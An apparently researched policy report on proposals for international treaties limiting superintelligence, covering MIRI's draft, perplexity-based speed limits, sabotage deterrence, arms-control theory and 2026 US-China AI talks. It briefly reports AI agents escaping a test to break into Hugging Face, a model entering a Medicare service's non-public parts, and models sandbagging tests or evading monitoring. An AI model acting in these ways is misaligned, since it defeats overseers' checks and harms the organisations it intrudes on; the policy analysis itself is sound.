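MIRI's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, would commit countries not to develop superintelligence "by any means", and to help prevent others from doing so, or at least not obstruct those efforts. Members would deny AI chips to countries that didn't join. MIRI wants nearly every country to join because a partial halt would not last. It estimated in 2025 that an American pause would gain about six months before a Chinese company caught up, and that a halt by both the US and China would gain a couple of years before somebody else did. The six-month estimate may now be too long, since the best Chinese open-weight model was about three months behind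 the leading public models in December 2026.

The Existential Risk Observatory proposed the Conditional AI Safety Treaty in TIME. The treaty builds on "if-then commitments", in which a government or company decides in advance what it will do if a model has a particular dangerous capability. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and others had recommended such commitments earlier in 2024. The treaty would not have stopped any AI development at the time it was proposed, because the observatory considered all existing AI far below the danger level.

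Andrea Miotti, who runs the campaign group ControlAI, and Akash Wasil wrote *Taking control* for the AI Safety Summit that Britain held in November 2023. The paper proposes a Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC) as the only place in the world allowed to work on the most advanced AI. Outside MAGIC, no company could train a model with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, the same limit that MIRI chose two years later. Projects below that cap but above a lower "danger threshold" would need to satisfy a regulator, and smaller projects would be free of MAGIC's rules. The consortium would also maintain an emergency system for halting AI development, and regulators would hold drills to find out how long a shutdown takes.

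The Economist's CERN-like body would only watch for danger and study safety, while MAGIC would also build the powerful systems itself once its researchers and world leaders had strong evidence that they could do so safely.

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023), by Robert Trager and colleagues, proposes an organisation that would audit countries rather than companies. It would certify countries whose laws and enforcement met agreed minimum standards. Certified countries would refuse to import goods made with AI from uncertified countries, and would not sell those countries chips. Civil aviation already works partly in this way. An international organisation audits how well countries oversee their airlines, and if a country's oversight is poor, the United States can stop its airlines adding American routes. The threat of trade restrictions is weaker against the United States or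 China, because few countries could afford to stop trading with either. The scheme also leaves out military AI.

In 2023, OpenAI suggested "something like an IAEA", the International Atomic Energy Agency, to inspect AI development. The IAEA was founded eleven years before the Non-Proliferation Treaty was signed, and an AI inspectorate could similarly start work before governments agreed on what to prohibit. OpenAI wrote that stopping superintelligence altogether "would require something like a global surveillance regime", and that even this might fail.

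### Who has to prove what?

The Conditional AI Safety Treaty would allow training until somebody finds evidence of danger, whereas MIRI's draft and Miotti and Wasil's plan would forbid it until somebody finds evidence of safety. The 2023 pause letter also took this second approach. The choice between them matters most when the evidence is ambiguous, as it was after the break-in at Hugging Face.

Suppose companies want to train 100 models, five of which are dangerous. If evaluators have to prove that a model is dangerous to stop it, and they catch four of the five, then all 95 safe models and one dangerous one go ahead. If companies have to prove that a model is safe, and they manage it for only a fifth of the safe models while evaluators wrongly clear one dangerous model in 50, then 19 safe models and, on average, 0.1 dangerous ones go ahead.

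The stricter approach gives up 76 safe models to avoid 0.9 dangerous ones. It is the better choice if a dangerous model does more than about 84 times as much harm as a safe one does good. The harm far exceeds that threshold if "dangerous" means capable of causing extinction, but probably doesn't reach it if "dangerous" means useful to people who write fraudulent emails.

While the science is immature, whichever side has the burden of proof will usually lose. The stricter approach would now amount to a ban, because developers can't yet show that an advanced model will stay under control. Under the looser approach, poor tests would let almost everything through.

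The burden of proof also affects who funds better safety research. A company that can't continue without evidence of safety has a strong reason to fund it, whereas a company that can continue until somebody finds a danger has little reason to look for one. Requiring evidence also gives companies a reason to present weak evidence as strong.

Under the safety policies that AI companies began to publish in 2023, a company tests its models for dangerous capabilities and promises precautions if it finds them. Miotti and Wasil object that this treats a model as safe until proven otherwise, the reverse of normal practice in high-risk industries. They add that the tests would need a complete list of dangerous capabilities, which nobody has, and that a company could abandon its policy if it thought a competitor was being reckless.

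Under the Conditional AI Safety Treaty, the burden of proof would shift from AI safety institutes to companies once the institutes find that loss of control is close. A company that wants to train a more general model would then have to convince a regulator that the risk is below a very low limit. This is a sensible compromise if the institutes notice the danger in time.

Under certification, governments have to show that their rules are good enough. An inspectorate could use either approach, depending on the safety standards it applied.

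### What makes a good trigger?

Rival governments need a trigger that they can measure, that companies can't easily game, and that takes effect early enough to prevent the harm.

"Too close to loss of control" is hard to measure. The Existential Risk Observatory would leave the judgement to national safety institutes, since they know how to test models and don't belong to the companies. But an American institute and a Chinese one could examine the same model and disagree. If either could start a halt alone, its government might use that power to stop a rival that had taken the lead, while requiring both to agree would let either government block a halt.

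A trigger based on an observable event would cause fewer disputes, but its wording would matter a great deal. The break-in at Hugging Face would have triggered a halt in July 2026 if a treaty had required one whenever AI agents escaped a test and attacked another organisation, but not if the treaty had required a halt only when agents kept operating while people tried to stop them.

Companies can avoid setting off a trigger when they know what it measures. For example, a company could split a project into parts that each stay below a limit, or test its model in a way that hides what it can do. The model might also recognise the test and perform badly on purpose.

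Timing a treaty is difficult because AI progress is uneven. Suppose negotiators cap training compute at one-fifth of the level they consider dangerous. If the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year, this margin lasts about 18 months. But MIRI cites an estimate that the transformer alone cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2. Another advance of that size would use up the margin at once.

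The Existential Risk Observatory warns that one more such breakthrough might lead to human-level AI after only a few months of training, and concludes that governments should have a treaty ready before then. MIRI concludes that governments should not wait for a trigger, because once a dangerous model exists, they also have to control how people run it.

In an open letter of July 2026, *Pacing the Frontier*, employees of AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to build tools that could "deliberately pace" automated AI development. They asked for the tools rather than an immediate halt, so people could sign whether or not they wanted development to slow down. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) puts the number of signatories at 1,134.

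### Perplexity as a speed limit

Such limits could use perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen before. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that developers should compare their models by this measure (Pachocki, 2026).

Training usually starts with pretraining, in which a model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a huge collection of text. If the model gave probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on to the N tokens that actually appeared, its average loss is

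L = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) ÷ N

Perplexity is e raised to the power L. A model with a perplexity of 4 is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. Better models have lower perplexity.

On 30 November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed a policy based on the measure. They want frontier developers to agree on limits to how far superintelligence may exceed human ability. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved and people became more capable, but a developer would have to show that it had enough safeguards before passing each one. The first limit would depend on whether people could still monitor what models do. Altman and Brockman call perplexity their "closest approximation of model IQ".

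Like MIRI's draft, this proposal puts the burden of proof on the developer, but only at each limit, and development continues between limits. Constantin points out that the proposal does not specify the first limit, who would check compliance or what would happen to a developer that broke the rules. It is therefore far from a treaty, though governments could use perplexity as a trigger in one.

Limits based on perplexity have an advantage over limits on training compute, which become less effective as training methods improve. If a better method produces a stronger model from the same compute, the improvement usually shows up in the model's perplexity. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) quotes a METR employee who, speaking personally, considered perplexity a much better basis for limits than compute for this reason.

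Researchers can also measure perplexity early. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, accepts that they can use pretraining loss to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote the article in reply to Pachocki and published Anthropic's own figures in it.

Comparing models from different companies is harder, partly because the companies divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict a 1,000-character passage equally well, each with a total loss of 500. If one divides the passage into 250 tokens, its average loss is 2 and its perplexity is 7.4. If the other uses 200 longer tokens, its average loss is 2.5 and its perplexity is 12.2. Measuring loss per character would remove this difference, since both models score 0.5. Inspectors would still have to agree on which text to test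 the models on, because a model trained mostly on computer code will do better on code than on novels.

Nobody knows at what perplexity a model becomes dangerous. Don't Worry About the Vase quotes the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which level of loss. Governments could therefore agree on a perplexity threshold and measure perplexity accurately, but still set the threshold too high.

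### Kaplan's objections

Kaplan's first objection is that perplexity does not measure anything a model learns after pretraining. After pretraining, companies use reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results on tasks such as solving scientific problems and writing code. *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应：只盯一个指标不够* (2026), from the Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网), gives Kaplan's figures. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same pretraining loss, but scored 127 and 142.5 on a combined measure of capability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3, but scored 137 to o3's 149. A limit on loss would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3.

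Don't Worry About the Vase observes that OpenAI's pretraining scores differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart. In that time, OpenAI's models became far better at reasoning, mostly through later stages of training. A treaty that relied on perplexity alone might have registered almost no progress.

Kaplan also thinks companies could easily game the measure by changing how they train a model so that its loss looks worse, even though the model is no weaker. Companies normally want their models to score well on tests, but a limit on perplexity would give them a reason to score badly. Inspectors would therefore have to look for hidden strength rather than exaggerated claims.

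Finally, a limit on pretraining would encourage companies to focus more on reinforcement learning, which Kaplan believes is more likely to give models goals that people did not intend. Anthropic uses thousands of reinforcement-learning environments, the simulated tasks in which a model earns rewards. According to Phoenix, the company has evidence that faulty environments contributed to some recent incidents. Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that Anthropic is also concerned that companies could use a pause to find better training methods and then advance faster when it ended.

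Anthropic competes with OpenAI, so it has an interest in which measure becomes standard. But the figures for GPT-4.5 and o3, which are OpenAI's own models, are a strong argument against using perplexity alone. Pachocki wanted limits based on loss together with other measurements, not on perplexity alone.

Kaplan would also track a model's overall capability after training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. The last two are closer to what a treaty would try to prevent, and Lorica argues that they deserve at least as much attention as ordinary measures of performance. They are also harder to check, because a model that is very good at evading monitoring may hide that ability, and only the companies know how much of their research AI does.

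Perplexity may be most useful as an early alarm. If a new model's loss fell faster than expected, evaluators could examine the model before the company began reinforcement learning. A false alarm would then lead to a few weeks of testing, which is much easier to accept than a long halt.

### How a halt would end

Governments that stop AI development also have to agree on when it can resume. A public statement in October 2025, which tens of thousands of people signed, called for a ban on superintelligence until there was "broad scientific consensus" that developers could build it safely and strong public support for doing so. MIRI suggests several possible conditions:

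- Safety researchers have solved problems in controlling AI successfully for years.
- Experts agree that methods for keeping superintelligence under control work.
- Strong measures prevent criminals and other dangerous users from obtaining powerful AI.
- A cautious development project operates under worldwide monitoring.

MIRI thinks this could take decades. A pause of about five years might reduce the risk substantially, but it might be too short, and governments could end a longer pause early.

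Ending a pause could be difficult. If the United States and China both had to approve the restart, the country that expected to fall behind would have a reason to keep asking for more evidence. Requiring "scientific consensus" would make it easier to delay, because somebody has to decide which scientists count and how many may disagree.

Some researchers hope that AI can shorten the wait by doing safety research itself. MIRI considers this too risky to rely on. The models would have to be capable enough to solve problems that people could not, yet safe enough for people to trust their answers.

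### Objections to a global halt

Opponents of a halt worry about who would control it. Governments would track chips, supervise training and restrict researchers, and these powers could help an authoritarian state. MIRI accepts this danger but thinks the present course is worse, because if a company built a superintelligence that obeyed it, between one and ten people might control the most powerful technology in history.

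That is a good reply to someone who expects superintelligence soon, but it will not persuade Narayanan and Kapoor, who expect AI to spread gradually through many organisations. The objection applies even more strongly to MAGIC, because a single laboratory with the world's only advanced AI would be an obvious target for any government or faction that wanted to dominate the others. Miotti and Wasil want MAGIC's member countries to govern it together, which would make a takeover harder but not remove the temptation.

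A halt would also delay benefits. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Brockman write that AI is already speeding up scientific discovery and helping to find treatments for diseases. They consider it "imperative to continue building smarter AI", even though they would rather never build superintelligence than lose control of it. MIRI replies that people could keep using existing models, and that the treaty would protect specialised AI such as self-driving cars. The Conditional AI Safety Treaty would also exempt AI built for a single task, such as finding new medicines.

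The loss depends on how long the halt lasts. About 60 million people die each year. If more advanced AI would have prevented 1% of those deaths, a ten-year halt would result in six million more deaths. To save as many lives on average, the halt would have to lower the probability of human extinction by 0.075 percentage points. If AI would have prevented 10% of deaths and the halt lasted 30 years, it would have to lower that probability by 2.25 points, which is three-quarters of the 3% risk that the median AI expert estimated in the 2022 forecasting tournament. Justifying a halt of several decades therefore requires either a much higher estimate of the risk or a lower estimate of the benefits.

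Enforcement might lead to war. Under MIRI's draft treaty, countries would begin with diplomacy and sanctions, but if these failed, they could use other means to "disrupt, slow, or impede" a project. The draft's procedure for settling disputes is meant to prevent unnecessary action of this kind. *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* (Miotti, 2026) lists only export controls, sanctions and cooperation between intelligence agencies as possible responses to countries outside the treaty.

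These milder measures might stop a small country that depends on imported chips. They would be much less effective against the United States or China, and neither could safely attack the other's data centres. MIRI admits that leaders who suspected a secret project might consider leaving the treaty and building superintelligence themselves. If each side expected the other to do so, a false accusation could restart the race.

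Many critics doubt that any major power would give up such an important technology. Miotti answers that no country has an interest in anyone, including itself, building something that could overpower every government. That is true if nobody can control the AI. But a government that expects to control its own superintelligence will want to build one, and a treaty would require it to give up the chance before anyone knows whether the government is right.

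The precedents that supporters cite for an AI treaty are weaker than they look. Miotti compares a ban on superintelligence with nuclear non-proliferation and notes that nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, but the Non-Proliferation Treaty let the five countries that already had nuclear weapons keep them. MIRI cites the 1995 protocol on blinding laser weapons, which banned a new kind of weapon before armies had used it widely. Countries gave up these lasers easily because their security didn't depend on them.

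MIRI acknowledges that governments were not worried enough in 2025 to accept its treaty. It suggests starting with transparency and confidence-building measures, then adding stricter rules as political support grows. This gradual approach resembles the history of nuclear arms control more closely than an immediate halt would, but it gives up some of the early action that MIRI considers essential.

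### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang offer an alternative in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang led the data company Scale AI at the time. They doubt that major powers would stop development when a model showed a dangerous ability such as hacking, because their armed forces want such abilities. Without good verification, each side would also suspect the other of continuing in secret.

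"Superintelligence Strategy", a 2025 paper, proposes relying on the threat of sabotage rather than a treaty, and calls this "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction". States would sabotage a rival's AI project if it seemed likely to let that rival dominate the others, or to escape the rival's control. They could begin with covert cyberattacks that spoiled training runs and, as a last resort, bomb the data centres.

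Deterrence requires no treaty or international organisation, so rivals could practise it even if they refused to negotiate. It could also restrain a state that would never join a treaty. But it still depends on a trigger, because each government has to decide when a rival's project has become dangerous enough to attack, and it may keep its criteria secret or change them in a crisis.

False alarms are therefore more dangerous than under a treaty, where a government could ask for an inspection first. If two rivals watch each other's AI projects, and each has a 5% chance every year of wrongly concluding that the other is about to succeed, the chance of at least one such mistake over ten years is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. Not every mistake would lead to an attack, but an attack on the territory of a nuclear power could start a much larger war.

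Sabotage may also come too late, because bombing a data centre can interrupt training but can't destroy a finished model that has been copied elsewhere. To act in time, a government would need much the same information about its rival's chips and training runs as treaty inspectors would, and would have to get it by spying.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang suggest that governments could make this arrangement more stable by making clear which projects they would sabotage and how they would escalate, and by building large data centres away from cities. Inspections, perhaps carried out partly by AI to protect secrets, could reassure rivals that a project was harmless. Two governments that did all this would have agreed on a trigger and a form of verification, even without signing a treaty.

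## Would the United States and China accept such a treaty?

The United States and China have agreed to talk about the dangers of AI and to warn each other of serious incidents, but not to limit what their companies or armed forces may build. Such limits would be a much bigger step, and rivals have seldom agreed to them for other technologies.

### Why rivals rarely limit their weapons

If two rivals each spend an extra $100 billion on weapons and neither gains on the other, both have wasted the money. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman ask why governments don't agree more often to save it. Their explanation is a trade-off. Each side has to see enough of the other's forces to detect cheating, but what it sees may also help it attack. A treaty is therefore possible only if

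monitoring needed to expose cheating ≤ monitoring a state can safely allow

Coe and Vaynman examine Iraq's weapons programmes after the 1991 Gulf War, the great powers between the world wars, and the superpowers during the Cold War. They calculate that these arms races account for almost 40% of all arming by states in the past two centuries. Iraq is the clearest example of the trade-off. Saddam Hussein's government gave up most of its banned weapons in the 1990s but kept obstructing UN inspectors. Inspectors who could go anywhere would also have learned how the regime protected itself, at a time when the United States wanted it to fall.

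Missile silos were unusually well suited to a treaty in 1972 because satellites could count them, and a country whose silos were visible still had submarines that its rival couldn't find. Data centres are less suitable because a rival could choose targets for bombing or sabotage from the list of chip locations that MIRI's draft treaty requires. A country could protect itself by hiding some chips, but the treaty has to prevent that.

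### Telling civilian AI from military AI

In *Dual Use Deception* (2023), Vaynman and Tristan Volpe apply the same reasoning to modern weapons technologies, comparing them on two variables. The first is how easily an outsider can distinguish military from civilian use. If the two look alike, inspectors have to look more closely. The second is how deeply the technology is built into a country's armed forces and economy. If it is present everywhere, a close look reveals many things unrelated to the treaty.

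The two variables give four combinations, for which the examples here are only illustrations:

| | Used in few places | Built into much of the economy or armed forces |
|---|---|---|
| **Military use easy to distinguish** | Long-range missiles in silos: counting from a distance is enough | Battleships: inspectors can count them without entering every shipyard |
| **Military use hard to distinguish** | Uranium enrichment: inspections are intrusive, but expose only a few plants | AI: inspections are intrusive and expose a great deal |

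Vaynman and Volpe expect cooperation to be least likely when a technology's military and civilian uses are hard to tell apart and the technology is widely used in both sectors. AI meets both conditions. The same chips and models can serve a bank or an army, and civilian and military organisations use AI for so many purposes that an inspector who could see all of it would learn much about what a country does.

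A treaty could make inspections less intrusive by covering only the largest AI training runs. Only a few companies carry out these runs, so inspectors could check them without seeing how banks and hospitals use finished models. Inspectors still could not tell a military training run from a civilian one. A limit on both would make the distinction unnecessary, but each government would then have to restrain its own armed forces.

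### Ten players and a catastrophe

Even if inspection were easy, each country might hope that others would make the sacrifices needed to avoid a disaster. The economists Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg studied this problem in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (2012). They had climate change in mind, but their experiment concerns any catastrophe that occurs once some threshold is crossed.

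In the experiment, 400 students played a game in 40 groups of ten. Each student could contribute up to 20 tokens. The first ten cost 10 cents each and the rest €1 each. Each token contributed paid every player in the group 5 cents. If the group's total fell short of a threshold, every player lost €15. Before contributing, players could propose a group target and pledge contributions, but the pledges were not binding.

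Some groups knew that the threshold was 150 chips, or 15 from each player. Others knew only that it lay between 100 and 200, with every number equally likely. Barrett and Dannenberg also varied whether the players knew the size of the loss, which in the uncertain version could be anything from €10 to €20.

Nearly all the groups that knew the threshold avoided the catastrophe, even when they didn't know exactly how large the loss would be. When the threshold was uncertain, cooperation collapsed. Players proposed ambitious targets, pledged less than the targets required, and then contributed less than they had pledged.

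The incentives explain the difference. With a known threshold of 150, a player who held back the last five chips would save €5 but make everyone, including themselves, lose €15. With an uncertain threshold, one more chip lowered the chance of catastrophe by only one percentage point, which was worth 15 cents to the contributor. Adding the usual 5 cents, the contributor paid €1 to get 20 cents back, although the chip was worth €2 to the group.

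If the possible thresholds covered a range of W chips, one more expensive chip would be worth contributing for selfish reasons when

€15 ÷ W + €0.05 > €1

This requires W to be below about 16, so the players would need to know the threshold to within about eight chips either way. In a 2014 follow-up, Barrett and Dannenberg found that cooperation did depend on reducing the uncertainty below a dividing line, and that smaller reductions were not enough.

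The "credible evidence" in The Economist's condition concerns whether an existential risk exists. But the players in the uncertain groups knew a catastrophe was possible, and they still failed to prevent it because nobody knew how much restraint was enough. Evidence about where the danger begins may therefore help a treaty more than evidence that raises the estimated risk from 5% to 10%. For AI, that threshold is very uncertain. Proposed limits on training runs differ by a factor of a thousand, and some researchers doubt there is any danger to avoid.

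Unlike these students, the United States and China are only two players, which helps. If two players shared the same total stakes, each would get back €1 for every €1 chip they contributed under the uncertain threshold, so neither would gain by holding back. Governments can also inspect each other and punish cheating, and they deal with each other for decades.

But governments racing to build superintelligence may believe that they could profit from a rival's restraint and that crossing the threshold might lead to victory. The players in the experiment had neither incentive. They also knew the rules of their game, while governments disagree about what they stand to gain or lose. The experiment is good evidence about how an uncertain threshold weakens cooperation, but we cannot use it to estimate how likely a treaty is.

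### From Geneva to Shenzhen

American and Chinese officials met in Geneva in May 2024 for their first government talks on AI. The United States sent senior security officials and technical experts. According to The Economist's *AI creates a fearsome cold-war-style dilemma* (2026), people familiar with the talks said that China sent political officials, who refused to discuss AI safety until the United States lifted its export controls on advanced chips.

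In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed on "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Neither country gave up much by agreeing, since neither is known to have wanted a machine to make that decision. The promise also could not be verified, because no inspector can tell from outside what software a nuclear command system uses.

Talks resumed under President Trump. In May 2026, Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) reported that Trump and Xi had agreed in Beijing to hold government discussions. Officials held the first in New York in September, as part of trade negotiations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the discussion did not cover chip export controls. China had therefore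 dropped the condition it set in Geneva, at least for talks.

Xi then visited Washington, and on 26 September the two governments announced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for reporting incidents. They also planned a memorandum on preventing crises between their armed forces, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

The White House, which officially uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general, called the new forum the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and said both leaders had agreed to the term. China's foreign ministry called it the "AI Dialogue". Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that nobody had explained which incidents would justify using the channel.

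A recent incident may have encouraged the agreement. *中美AI具体谈了什么？* (Wang, 2026), an essay on the Chinese site Huxiu, relays a CNN story about a Chinese cargo ship in the Middle East. A chatbot used by an American military intelligence analyst produced a report that the ship was carrying nuclear weapons parts to Iran. Aircraft had taken off and special forces had assembled to board the ship when a senior analyst reread the report and found it baseless.

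Wang points out that CNN published the story on 18 September, two days before the New York talks. That order is weak evidence that one caused the other. Neither government has connected them, and the leaders had already agreed in May to hold AI talks. But the mistake happened in the spring, so American officials may have known about it long before the public did.

### What happened in November

The next exchange was due in November. On 10 November the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said in a speech that he expected the two sides to compare ways of testing advanced models before release and of keeping human judgement in command (ChinaTechNews, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that China's public summary mentioned neither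 topic. Public documents also did not specify who would staff the incident channel or what a government should do after receiving an alert.

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI, and that AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Xinhua's *Си Цзиньпин встретился с Д. Трампом в китайском городе Шэньчжэнь* (2026), the Russian version of China's official account, gives a more general statement from Xi, who called on the two countries to coordinate, prevent AI risks and make sure that AI always stays under human control.

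Trump told NBC that he and Xi wanted "at least minimum guardrails" for AI but "didn't get into the definition" (BigGo Finance, *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit*, 2026). The same day, he said he would not allow strong regulations meant to control and suppress the technology. On 28 November, Udinmwen reported in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) that neither side had explained how the pledge on military AI would work. It is unclear whether officials also held the separate round of the dialogue due that month.

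The talks therefore produced a broader principle than the 2024 statement, which covered only nuclear weapons, but no published rules. The principle is also weaker than it sounds, because a promise to involve a human would not have prevented the danger in the operation against the Chinese cargo ship. Humans took part in every stage of that operation, and the danger arose because they trusted what the chatbot had written.

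Meanwhile, the two countries continued to compete. On 16 November, three days before the summit, the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad. Bessent said American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. Trump and Xi were due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

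### Why this is not arms control

Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, classifies the September agreement as a set of confidence-building measures. Its purpose is to lower the risk of an accidental conflict. It does not restrain either country's AI development or change the balance between them, and it has no verification or enforcement.

Suppose AI agents at an American laboratory escape from a test and break into a Chinese hospital's computers. Chinese officials might think the US government was attacking them. An early warning from the US government could stop them from retaliating, especially if it came with records showing what the agents had done, because a government that had attacked on purpose would also claim it was an accident.

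A government can send a warning only if it knows about the incident. In June 2026 an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian Medicare statistics service, and Information Age reported that Australia's government did not learn of the breach until September. Even without a treaty, a channel between Washington and Beijing would work better if each country had a modest regulator that received prompt incident reports from companies.

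The channel also needs an agreed definition of a serious incident. In a Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article summarised by EconoTimes, Christopher LaRoche warns that without shared criteria one side might mistake a technical failure for an attack. Wang thinks China will resist any arrangement that lets the United States alone decide what counts as a serious threat. Even with an agreed definition, either government could stop answering. China broke off climate talks in 2022 because Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House, had visited Taiwan.

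Confidence-building measures can lead to stronger agreements by giving officials practice in working together. In May, The Economist described three possible levels of cooperation: talking, adopting the same safety tests but keeping the results private, and sharing the results and accepting checks on them. By September the two countries had agreed to talk. Bessent's plan to compare testing methods would be a step towards adopting the same tests. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution suggests starting with non-sensitive technical information, but Jeffrey Ding of George Washington University warns that data used to monitor a model's safety are hard to separate from data useful for building one.

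### Calls at the United Nations

Other governments wanted more than a dialogue between two countries. At the UN in September 2026, Finland and Norway led a group of 22 countries in declaring that people must keep control of AI. Secretary-General António Guterres called for "responsible pacing" of AI, and the UN's scientific panel warned that current safeguards were "unravelling", according to Aguirre's *Statement* (Future of Life Institute, 2026). Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Clément Delangue of Hugging Face told the Security Council they wanted common standards for testing models and better disclosure of incidents.

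Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote after Xi's visit that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" (Stan, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, 2026). By contrast, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson said the UN should be the main channel for governing AI, though China was also willing to talk to the United States directly (Xinhua, *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue*, 2026).

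The UN calls show that concern extends well beyond the AI industry, but the countries making them have little of the computing power a treaty would limit. The Economist puts the combined American and Chinese share of frontier computing power at 90%. Unless the United States changes its position, an agreement will probably have to start with those two countries and add others later. China's preference for the UN need not prevent that, since China has already accepted the bilateral dialogue.

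### Does arms control need parity?

Mahmood (2026) argues in *The AI accord leaves weapons out* that past strategic arms agreements worked because they regulated power between equals. SALT II, START and New START, for example, set identical limits for both sides. Mahmood says every such bilateral agreement came either when the two sides were at overall parity or after one country accepted a disadvantage because it could not win.

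The second possibility makes the claim hard to disprove, since almost any unequal treaty would fit it. Mahmood also writes that no country leading in a critical technology has ever agreed to give up its overall advantage. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 comes close to a counterexample. It limited the battleships of the United States, Britain and Japan in the ratio 5:5:3. The United States could probably have outbuilt both rivals, but it scrapped most of the battleships it had under construction and accepted equality with Britain. Congress was reluctant to pay for a naval race, which made winning one less attractive.

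The treaty also shows the weakness of unequal limits. Many Japanese officers resented their country's smaller share, and Japan withdrew at the end of 1936. Parity may therefore matter more for keeping an agreement than for signing one.

Whether the United States and China are equals in AI depends on what one measures:

| Measure | United States compared with China | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the world's AI computing power since 2022 | 72% to about 10% | Bogaart and colleagues |
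| Domestic production of AI computing power | About 25 times as much | Mahmood |
| Lead of the best laboratories | 6–12 months | Mahmood |
| Best score in a public ranking of chatbots, from Stanford's 2026 AI Index | 1,503 to 1,464 | Wang |

The gap in the last row is small, as users would prefer the American model in about 55% of direct comparisons. Chatbot preferences are a poor guide to military or scientific value, and Mahmood gives no source for the estimates in the second and third rows. Still, the table suggests that China is much closer to the United States in models than in the means of producing them. Much of China's computing power comes from American chips that Chinese companies have smuggled in or rent abroad, so stricter controls could widen the gap.

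### Should America widen its lead first?

According to Mahmood, some American policymakers want to extend the US lead by up to two years before negotiating, and expect China to accept a poor deal rather than wait for a worse one.

Suppose the United States is nine months ahead of China and wants to extend its lead to 24 months before negotiating. If export controls cut China's rate of progress to half of America's, the lead would grow by six months a year and take two and a half years to reach 24 months. That delay would be too long for someone who fears superintelligence within a few years, though someone who thinks the danger is decades away could accept it.

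A longer lead may also make the United States less willing to sign. Suppose a race has three possible outcomes. With probability r, people lose control of AI and both countries suffer a loss L. Otherwise one country wins a gain G and the other loses the same amount. If the leader's chance of winning a controlled race is w, the race is worth

(1 − r) × (2w − 1) × G − r × L

to the leader. A treaty that reliably stopped both would be worth zero, so the leader should prefer it when this value is negative. The table shows how high r has to be:

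| Leader's chance of winning | If losing control is as bad as losing the race | If losing control is ten times as bad |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | Any risk | Any risk |
| 60% | Above 17% | Above 2% |
| 70% | Above 29% | Above 4% |
| 90% | Above 44% | Above 7% |

When the two countries are level, neither expects to gain from the race, so even a small risk of disaster makes a treaty attractive to both. This is the best argument for Mahmood's claim. As one country pulls ahead, it will tolerate a greater risk before it agrees to stop. In this simple model, the country that is behind always does better with the treaty, so widening the lead puts pressure on the country that already has more reason to sign.

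A treaty that froze American and Chinese computing power at their present levels would preserve the American lead, so China would have good reason to refuse. Tong Zhao of the Carnegie Endowment told The Economist that Chinese strategists are generally sceptical of agreements with a technologically superior rival. In the 19th century, foreign powers forced China to sign "unequal treaties" that opened its ports and gave up territory, and Chinese officials are wary of accepting permanent second place in AI.

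A limit on the size of each training run might be more acceptable. Both countries would face the same ceiling, although the United States could carry out more runs below it. The limit would bind the leader first, which is why Dodge and Hochberg suspect China of favouring arms control. They argue that American courts would enforce a treaty at home, while the Communist Party would let Chinese companies cheat. They compare this with Germany's violations of the Treaty of Versailles, which other governments knew about but lacked the will to punish.

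Their argument is a good reason not to rely on promises, but it doesn't show that agreement is impossible. The Soviet Union was also a hostile one-party state, and American inspectors watched it destroy missiles under the INF Treaty. Versailles is a warning about what can happen after inspectors find a violation, when governments have to decide whether to act on it.

### Could a shared danger or accident replace parity?

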